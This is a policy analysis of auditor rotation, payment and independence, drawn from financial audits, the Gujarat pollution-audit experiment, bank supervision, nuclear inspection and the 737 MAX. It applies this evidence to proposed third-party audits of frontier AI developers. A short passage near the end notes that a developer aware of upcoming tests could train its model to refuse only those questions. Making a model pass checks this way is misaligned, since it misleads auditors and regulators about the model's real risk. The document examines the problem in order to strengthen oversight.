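The best evidence for partner rotation comes from China, where Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor requires before a company publishes its accounts. They found more adjustments in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The last-year result resembles the finding that the Argentine loan officers rated companies more honestly when a colleague was about to take over their files.

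Even within China, the benefit depended on local conditions. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 listed companies between 2004 and 2011 and found better audits in the three years after a forced partner change. The improvement was greatest in provinces with less developed legal systems and many competing audit firms. Rotation did not help where the law was more developed or a few large audit firms dominated. Perhaps the threat of legal action already kept auditors honest in the more developed provinces, so rotation had less to correct. AI auditing has little settled law, like the provinces where rotation helped most, but it also has very few auditors, like the markets where rotation did not help.

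Chinese partners are also allowed to return to a former client after two years away, which can undo some of the benefit of rotation. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* finds that partners were more likely to return to companies that had faced larger audit adjustments shortly before the two years ended. Partners who returned tended to treat their old clients more favourably. A company that dislikes a new partner's corrections may therefore only have to wait for the old one to return, unless the break is too long to wait out.

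### Why do the studies disagree?

Nobody outside an audit can see whether the auditor noticed a problem and kept quiet, so researchers rely on indirect signs of quality, and different signs can give different answers. Horton and colleagues (2021) studied Italy when it required both partner and firm rotation. They attributed the improvement in audits to the new partners and found no further improvement from new firms. Federsel found that the list of key audit matters changed a great deal under new firms but hardly at all under new partners. These results are compatible, because a new firm may write about different issues without changing how reliable the company's figures are.

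Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are especially easy to misread. If a company overstates its profit in year four and a new partner who arrives in year six finds the error, rotation has worked, but a researcher who counts restatements by the year of announcement might blame the new partner. Laurion and colleagues (2017) separated misstatements from their later announcement and found that, after forced partner changes in the US, misstatements were no more common but companies discovered and announced more of them. Other American studies are less favourable. Kuang and colleagues (2020) found misstatements more likely after forced partner changes, and Litt and colleagues (2014) found lower reporting quality for two years.

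Many studies are also hard to interpret because they include companies that chose to change auditors. Such a company may have quarrelled with a strict auditor and looked for a more lenient one. If its accounts then get worse, the cause may be its reason for changing rather than the change itself. Studies that only compare long-serving auditors with recent ones have a similar weakness, because companies in trouble may change auditors more often.

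A study's results also depend on which years it covers. An auditor's inexperience does most harm at the start, while the Italian and Chinese evidence suggests that auditors are stricter near the end. A study that follows companies for only two years after a change will therefore capture most of the harm from rotation and miss part of the benefit. However, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) found signs of better first-year audits at smaller listed companies in Germany, and suggest that auditors wanted to impress other companies that would soon have to find a new audit firm.

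### South Korea: the regulator picks the next firm

Under most rotation rules, the company still chooses its next auditor. South Korea has restricted that choice since 2019, in response to an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering uncovered in 2015. A listed company may choose its auditor for six consecutive years, and then the financial regulator appoints one for the next three. Evidence from Korea can therefore show the effect of combining rotation with outside appointment, but not the effect of either one alone.

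The results conflict. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, link appointment of auditors by the regulator to better financial reporting. They looked mainly at whether companies smoothed their earnings by moving profit between years to make results look steadier. A Korean study, *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, also found that when the system began, audit quality improved significantly at companies with appointed auditors, relative to companies that chose their own. But the Korean Accounting Association, in research for the regulator, could not confirm any clear improvement, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. One difficulty is that the regulator does not publish which companies it assigns auditors to, so researchers have to work this out from the law.

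A study of the system's first three years, *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, may help reconcile some of these findings. On average, audit quality fell at companies whose auditors the regulator had appointed, but it rose where the previous auditor had served for six years or more. The regulator appoints an auditor after a company has chosen its own for six years, even if the company changed firms during that time. A company that changed firms in its fourth year would therefore lose the new auditor after only a couple of years, along with that auditor's knowledge of the company, before much familiarity had developed. The study recommends using the system only for companies that have kept the same auditor for at least six years. The Korean Accounting Association found no difference in audit quality between six and nine years of free choice, so it suggested extending the period to nine, according to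 Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*.

An older Korean system gives another reason for caution, since choosing an auditor on a company's behalf evidently does not guarantee a tougher audit. Before 2019, the regulator sometimes appointed auditors for selected companies. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (2021) compared the same companies in years with and without an appointed auditor, and found no improvement in accruals, audit hours or the auditors' willingness to qualify their opinions. The companies were also no less likely to just meet or beat their profit benchmarks, which can be a sign of manipulation.

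Korean companies complain mostly about the cost. The average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. The same reform also introduced standard audit hours and audits of companies' internal controls, so the new appointment system explains only part of the increase. But *Does excellence in corporate governance restrain audit fee* found that fees fell significantly when companies finished their three years with an appointed auditor and could choose their own again, which suggests that the system did raise fees. The fall may mean that appointed auditors had overcharged companies that could not refuse them. It may also mean that audit firms were again cutting their prices to win clients, and were again under pressure to please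 them.

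## Does it matter more who chooses and pays the inspector?

Who chooses and pays the inspector probably matters more than rotation, judging by a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. On paper, the state already required rotation by barring firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the audits were still unreliable. When researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% and the plants polluted less.

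### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires a private firm to do the audit. The firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. A plant that submits no audit can lose its water and electricity, and an audit firm that submits a false one can lose its certification.

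Before running the experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) heard from regulators, auditors and plants that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper one cost roughly $800 at a textile plant, and most of the plants were textile factories. At these prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

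The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the existing system.

| | Ordinary plants | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central fund, about $900 whatever the auditor reported |
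| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20% of the readings again without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, about $1,050 per audit for the more accurate half of auditors and $700 for the least accurate quarter |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of ordinary plants. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, and that 73% were just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

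Across all pollutants, auditors of ordinary plants overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points, while auditors under the new system overstated it by about 5. Some false reporting remained, since these auditors still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned it to. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest firms. Rotating firms under the old terms would give each new firm the same reasons to be lenient as the one it replaced.

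About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants in the new system than at other plants. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and air pollution showed no clear difference. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants outside the new system. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

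The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This is probably because truthful audits led plants to clean up where they had reason to fear the regulator's response. The regulator threatened to close plants, or cut off their electricity, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

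### Which change made the difference?

Nobody knows how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better audits. Rechecks would achieve less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little could not afford to take the samples.

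South Korea's system of appointed auditors fits this argument. The regulator chooses the auditor but the company still pays, and studies disagree about whether audits improved.

Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus mattered. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to ordinary plants, when the bonus began. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of each year, so the new auditors may explain part of the jump. The evidence on rechecks is more tentative. Audit firms that had recently been rechecked became more accurate at ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check their work there too.

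Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced very roughly $7,300 in benefits. But two years may be too short to judge it, because the colleges could eventually start colluding with the auditors they check. Regularly rotating the colleges could help by making collusion harder to keep up.

### Auditors who return to the same factory

Big brands often pay for audits of working conditions in their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had been to the factory before, and also when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

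Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, so a brand that rotates auditors by replacing veterans with beginners may lose as much as it gains. Reassigning experienced auditors to factories they have not visited before would avoid both inexperience and repeat visits by the same auditors.

This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because nobody assigned the teams at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose customers pay. A factory may also have fixed problems since the team's last visit, so a shorter list of violations could be accurate. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Hugill, 2014) plausibly describes audits by teams with an ongoing relationship as more lax, but a count of violations cannot show which reports were false the way a second measurement did in Gujarat.

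### One bank, two supervisors

State and federal supervisors take turns examining American banks that hold a state charter. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* explains that each bank is examined every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size and condition. The examiners rate the bank's soundness from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used these turns in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare the two supervisors at the same banks. Their main sample covered banks with assets below $10 billion from 1996 to 2010. The law fixes the timetable, so a troubled bank cannot arrange for the gentler examiner to come next. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, although both applied the same rules. State supervisors also upgraded banks more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades.

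Agarwal and colleagues report that banks were more likely to get into severe distress later where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. They attribute the leniency to how much each supervisor cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

An inspector can therefore be too lenient because of their employer's priorities, even without a private deal with the company. A government agency that is supposed to help its national AI industry grow might have the same problem, even if no developer pays it. Alternating between two supervisors helped these banks' customers because one was stricter, and would have achieved little if both had been equally lenient.

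### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs its own inspectors, so a power plant can't hire them, dismiss them or cut their pay. The agency's predecessor tried out resident inspectors at plants in 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The programme expanded quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector.

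The NRC limits how long inspectors can stay in one posting so that they don't grow too close to the people they work beside. The limit was seven years from 1997 until September 2025, when the agency raised it to ten, and the agency can make exceptions. In June 2026, the NRC extended the ten-year limit to resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities (NRC, 2026).

Hanson (2025) pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the old limit forced inspectors to relocate at least every seven years, which made the posts hard to fill. Safford records that the commission also accepted a wider range of qualifications and let inspectors telework full-time for up to three years after a posting ends.

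The agency's staff argued that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* tells managers to watch each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable, and to record in the annual performance review whether the inspector is objective. Managers also consider whether inspectors verify information from the plant themselves. The manual defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the plant.

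These safeguards have had problems. In 2024 NRC introduced a process that allowed exceptions to the seven-year limit, but another of its manuals still applied the limit to everyone. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that such inconsistency can undermine perceptions of regulatory integrity and help create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The agency responded by deleting the stricter rule. In 2025 its measure of whether inspectors were getting experience at other sites received a red rating, which NRC blamed on the government shutdown.

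The NRC's experience is good evidence of the drawbacks of rotation but poor evidence of its benefits. It does not show whether an inspector in their ninth year overlooks more than one in their third. The commission has asked its staff to assess how the new limit affects recruitment and retention, but that assessment would not show whether inspectors had become more lenient.

### When the inspector works for the company

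By contrast, some of the inspectors for Boeing's 737 MAX were the company's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Under a programme that Congress had mandated, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated part of aircraft certification to manufacturers. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives checked the company's designs against FAA requirements on the agency's behalf.

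The House Transportation Committee (2020) listed conflicts of interest among these representatives as one of five main concerns in its preliminary findings that March. Its *Final Committee Report*, published in September, covered the subject again in a chapter on FAA oversight and delegation. According to AirInsight, the report documented several cases in which representatives failed to give the FAA important information that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the design did not change adequately.

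If Boeing had replaced each representative every three years, the new one would still have drawn a Boeing salary, reported to Boeing managers and depended on Boeing for promotion. Rotation might have weakened a few personal ties, but it would not have made it safer for representatives to report problems.

FAA managers overruled the conclusions of the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). These experts already worked for the government and had apparently resisted the company's view. Moving the experts to other projects would have left the same managers free to overrule their successors. Requiring managers to publish their reasons for overruling an expert would be more useful.

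Even an honest, more independent inspector might have approved the aircraft if they had only checked compliance. Good Morning America reports that the committee concluded the aircraft complied with the rules but was still unsafe. Boeing had also withheld safety information that the rules did not require it to share.

The committee's findings warrant some caution. Fortune (2020) notes that the majority party's staff drew the conclusions, although the Transportation Department's inspector general had also investigated the certification. More importantly, an inquiry that begins with two crashes can show how delegated inspection failed in this case, but not how often it works well.

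### Which measures have the best evidence?

This ranking is based on how strong the evidence is that each measure makes inspections more honest, not on how large its effect might be.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent assignment, central payment, rechecks and accuracy bonuses together | The randomised experiment by Duflo and colleagues, which also measured pollution | One Indian state, two years, and no way to separate the parts |
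| 2 | Giving the inspector a different employer | The comparison of state and federal bank supervisors by Agarwal and colleagues | Both employers were public agencies |
| 3 | Rotation alone | Laboratory games, Argentine loan officers and decades of financial audits | Results conflict, and new auditors need time to learn |
| 4 | Rechecks or accuracy bonuses alone | Changes in auditors' reports during the Gujarat experiment | Other things changed at the same time |
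| 5 | Having the customer pay instead of the company under inspection | The factory audits that Short and colleagues studied | Nobody assigned the payer at random |
| 6 | Ending inspection by the company's own employees | The congressional inquiry into the 737 MAX | A single case, chosen because it failed |

The third and fourth places are close. Researchers have studied rotation far more than rechecks, but the results are so mixed that one good trial of rechecks alone could reverse the order. The last place reflects a lack of comparative studies and is not evidence that companies can safely inspect themselves.

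### How closely does AI risk resemble pollution?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, or even to environmental regulation in other countries. For AI, the answer probably differs between parts of the package.

Rechecking worked in Gujarat because there was a physical quantity to measure. The colleges tested for the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Some AI tests would be even easier to recheck because a model, unlike smoke, can be kept unchanged. If a developer keeps an exact copy of its model and the test settings, a second team can repeat a biological test months later. The recheck would expose an auditor who had invented a score or tested the wrong model.

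It would be much less useful for finding out how dangerous the model is, because two careful teams using different methods could get quite different results. An accuracy bonus might even do harm, because auditors paid more for matching the second team's score would have a reason to use the standard method and little reason to look for a danger that everyone else had missed.

Pollution also has numerical limits, such as the 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre that was the limit in Gujarat. There is no agreed limit on how much an AI model can help someone with a biological weapon, so two honest auditors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model should be released.

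Independent assignment and central payment should be easier to copy, because they don't require anyone to measure the risk precisely. Proposals to have insurers rather than developers pay AI auditors are also meant to break the financial link between auditor and developer. The main difficulty is that there are few auditors. Thirty-four audit firms took part in the second year in Gujarat, but an AI regulator might find only two or three qualified firms without ties to a given developer, and a lottery among so few would be easy to predict. An auditor might also go easy on a developer in the hope of getting consulting work there later.

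Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping auditors with a client for more than a year when they first have to learn its business, as financial auditors do. AI auditors would probably need longer assignments too.

Advance warning is a problem in both fields. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. An AI developer that knows which test is coming could train its model to refuse those questions without making it refuse similar ones.

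Finally, the plants that reduced their pollution were the ones with the most to fear from the regulator, which could cut off their electricity. A truthful audit of an AI developer might change very little if no one could delay the release of its model, or if the developer expected that no one ever would.

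## What do AI laws require of outside auditors?

Illinois is the first US state to require AI developers to hire outside auditors, starting in 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would extend a similar requirement nationwide and add licensed assessors for the largest developers. Under both, the developer would choose its own auditor and could keep the same one indefinitely. The rules ban some obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes to keep a client would still have a reason to please it.

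### Which laws require audits?

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check their compliance. It covers developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois enacted the law in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law will require, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

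California and New York had already passed similar laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Illinois closely followed their definitions and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement in either state, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the earlier laws generally leave developers to assess and disclose their own risks. If a developer reports that it ran its biological test before release, neither law requires it to hire an outsider to check.

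Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

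The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit of a developer if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up that had spent $2 billion but earned only $100 million would need an auditor under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds and the threshold for computing power, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models would stay outside the act until Congress changed it.

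Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) created a voluntary pilot, due to run from July 2027 to June 2030, in which the state's consumer protection department approves up to five independent verification organisations. These organisations are a version of the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed. A developer that has its model verified can use the result as evidence if someone sues it for injury or property damage, but not if the state takes action against it. The legislature later replaced these provisions with "substantially similar" ones in a second bill, HB 5222, according to a Connecticut General Assembly analysis (2026). That bill became Public Act 26-100 (UConn, *2026 Legislative Session Summary*, 2026).

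As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. The bill failed. Virginia has so far only told a state commission to study independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for them.

The White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies on 29 September 2026. It calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work, according to Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026).

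| | Who is covered | What the auditor checks | Conflict-of-interest rules | Who gets the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the developer followed its own framework | No financial interest in each other, and no pay tied to results | The developer and, apparently, the Under Secretary |
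| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the developer's precautions are adequate | Left to regulations | The developer and the Under Secretary, and the US Attorney General on request |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Whether the developer met the act's main requirements, including following its framework | Same two bans as the FRONTIER audit | The developer |
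| Connecticut pilot | Developers that volunteer | Whether a model meets risk levels that the IVO proposed | Each IVO's own policies, which the state reviews | Not specified |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | Whether internal controls work | Undefined, in Desai's account | A board committee oversees the findings |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | – |

### What would the auditor check?

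Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would report each year whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, and could recommend better ways of following it. The auditor would not have to judge whether the tests promised in the framework were any good, even if the only test was a multiple-choice biology quiz. The Illinois auditor would also check other duties, such as publishing a report on each new model and making no materially misleading statements about its risks, but a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

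The FRONTIER Act has two safeguards against weak frameworks, neither of which Illinois has. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. These requirements could rule out a mere quiz, but the bill lists only the topics they must cover and lets the Under Secretary decide how strict they are.

The largest developers would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing both by probability and size. Suppose a model was expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. On a simple calculation, the expected loss would be $10 billion, so the precautions would be adequate. If the chance were 6%, the expected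 loss would be $60 billion and they would be inadequate.

Nobody can measure such a probability with much confidence, so a great deal would depend on the IVO's judgement. An IVO that shared the developer's optimism could pass a dangerous model in good faith. The definition also gives developers a reason to predict large benefits, and their predictions may be hard to disprove before release.

Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of that plan adequate before granting the licence, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks would advise on both decisions. For example, a panel on biological risk could advise the Under Secretary to refuse an applicant whose only test was a quiz.

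Connecticut gives IVOs similar freedom. Under the original act, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets, although Fathom describes the state as setting the safety goals. The department then agrees on minimum standards with each IVO it approves. Five IVOs could therefore use five different definitions, and a developer could choose the one that is easiest to meet. The department can suspend an IVO whose process is ineffective or misleading, which should remove the worst, but an IVO that is only lenient might not be suspended.

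### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, the developer picks its compliance auditor and pays the fee. The same arrangement produced the many false reports in Gujarat, but the two acts add a rule that neither the developer nor the auditor may make the fee depend on the result.

That ban stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from switching auditors after a bad one. If an auditor reported that the developer had skipped a biological test, it would receive its full fee for that year, but the developer could lawfully replace it, and it would lose all later fees from that client.

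The largest developers would also choose their own IVO, though only from those with a federal licence. Licensing should exclude unqualified firms and gives an IVO something to lose by being lenient. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO would therefore have a strong reason to put its doubts in writing.

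Like reputation, this threat works as a safeguard only if failures come to light. The Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs existed, because every very large developer would need an IVO. The licence is the main thing an IVO would lose, since the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

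The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This resembles the rechecks in Gujarat, but those were routine, whereas the Under Secretary could go years without ordering one.

### What counts as a conflict of interest?

For compliance audits, both texts forbid a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. Neither text defines the phrase, but it clearly covers an audit firm that owns shares in the developer, or a developer that has invested in the audit firm. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a firm that earns most of its income from advising the developer, or one whose lead auditor personally owns shares in the developer.

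The audit report must list the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they have. A developer could still comply with a report disclosing that the lead auditor owns shares in the developer, unless a regulator or court decided that those shares counted as the audit firm's own interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend a stricter rule that would bar lead auditors from holding any direct stake.

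Neither text sets a cooling-off period. An auditor could sign a developer's report in March and start working for that developer in April. A developer's safety manager could also join the audit firm and check tests they had designed, provided the firm disclosed the conflict.

The FRONTIER Act's rules for IVOs might be much stricter, because an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry as a whole, not just of its client. But the bill leaves the details to the Under Secretary, who would have to require IVOs to report their funding sources and to check the independence of their own staff and leaders. A strict version could be hard to apply in such a small field. The Under Secretary would have to decide, for example, whether a researcher who left a developer two years ago but still holds its shares is independent enough.

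The bill would also require GAO to report every year on IVOs' independence from the industry and threats to it. GAO could only recommend changes, but a yearly outside review might reveal a gradual loss of independence that nobody would notice in a single licensing decision.

The White House accord is even vaguer. Desai objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to test only some of them and then publish a favourable report. Customers might mistake that report for approval of the whole system.

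Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would probably gain from rules requiring accreditation. This gives more reason to doubt the proposed remedy than the complaint, which firms with no accreditation to sell could fairly make too. Much of the complaint also applies to Illinois, where the act requires "demonstrated competence" but creates no licence or register of approved auditors.

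### Who sees the report, and what can they do?

In Illinois, the auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the act does not entitle them to the full report, even on request.

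Some redaction is sensible, because a full account of how testers got biological advice out of a model could help an attacker. But officials may need the redacted pages to judge whether the test was sound. The developer must explain the nature of each redaction and keep the original report, so a court might still obtain it in a lawsuit.

The FRONTIER Act would give regulators more information, but its rules on redaction are hard to follow. One clause would give federal officials a redacted copy of the compliance audit, while another would require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it had redacted. The bill is clearer about IVOs. They would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not withhold a bad report. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven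 days to submit a supplementary report.

The auditors' own access also differs. Illinois entitles auditors to the materials they reasonably need, while the federal bill adds access to records, personnel and systems. This could determine whether an auditor may interview the people who ran the biological test or must rely on their written account. Under both texts, a developer may require compliance auditors to work on its premises and restrict what they copy or write down, which could make it harder for a later auditor to check their work.

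In Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The state cannot delay a model's release over poor audit results.

The FRONTIER Act's penalties would be heavier, at up to $1 million per violation per day. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Defying such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

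This resembles the power to cut off a factory's electricity, which seems to have made truthful audits matter in Gujarat. But the Secretary could act only when the danger was present or impending. If an IVO reported that a developer's biological test was too weak to show whether the model was dangerous, the Secretary might not have enough evidence to stop the release.

### Could regulators add rotation?

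The Illinois act, the original Connecticut act, and the audit and IVO provisions of the FRONTIER Act set no limit on how long an auditor may serve one developer. US law is stricter about financial audits, where the lead partner must leave the audit after five years.

The FRONTIER Act would probably let the Under Secretary require rotation for IVOs, because it would grant the power to write their conflict-of-interest rules and any other rules reasonably necessary to oversee them. The bill gives no such clear power over the yearly compliance auditors. It also sets no term length for members of the expert panels and no rule on whether they could work for a developer afterwards, so the Under Secretary would have to decide both when setting up the panels.

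The shortage of qualified auditors may be a reason to delay rotation. GAO would report each year on how many IVOs are licensed and whether they could meet demand, which would help show when rotation had become feasible.

The Illinois act requires lead auditors to sign their reports, and the federal FRONTIER Act would too. If developers leave the names in the published copies, outsiders could see how long each person has audited the same company and whether the findings become milder over time. That evidence might persuade a state to require rotation. But if the FRONTIER Act passed first, the state might not be able to, because the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers over third-party audits. Its sponsors aimed that clause at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

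## Could an AI audit panel rotate its members?

An AI audit panel could rotate its members. If they worked inside AI companies, though, moving them from one company to another would probably be better than rotating them off the panel, because there are too few qualified people to keep half of them waiting for a turn. Rotation is easiest for panels that mainly give advice, such as the two that the European Union and the United Nations have set up. On any panel, rotation would achieve little if the company being audited decided what evidence the next auditor could see.

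### The EU and UN panels

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and can alert it to serious risks. The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 members, and the Commission has filled every seat. Members serve two-year terms. The regulation doesn't limit how often the Commission can renew them, but the chair and vice-chair can hold those posts for only two terms.

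All 60 members' terms end together in mid-2028. The Commission could then keep everyone, in which case the panel would not rotate, or replace everyone and lose all their experience at once. Members are also harder to replace because the regulation calls for at least one from each country in the European Economic Area that has a suitable applicant, and no more than three from any country. Malta has one member, so replacing that person every two years would mean finding another qualified Maltese expert each time or leaving the country without a seat.

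During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publicly declare any other interest that might compromise them, including relevant interests of close family. But the membership rules set no cooling-off period, so someone could leave a developer the week before joining the panel and return the week after their term ends. The ban applies to members but not to their employers, so a researcher whose organisation tests models for developers may qualify.

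The panel's secretariat is responsible for identifying and managing conflicts of interest. Before the Commission adopted the regulation, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that managing conflicts would not be enough. Its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), said that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who held that a conflict of interest "must be eliminated". The letter also said that companies could successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceutical case that March. Experts with conflicts could sit on the AI Act's separate advisory forum instead.

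ICCL expected the Commission to find enough experts without conflicts of interest, since European governments fund many of the best academics. Most of the panel's members do work in academia. But experience of testing the most capable models is much rarer, and people usually get it by working with developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists seven of the panel's 60 members as authors, including its lead author, Miles Brundage. It lists two of the seven as working at METR and Apollo Research, which both test developers' models. This suggests that a small group of people is designing audits, testing models and advising the regulator, though it isn't evidence of bias.

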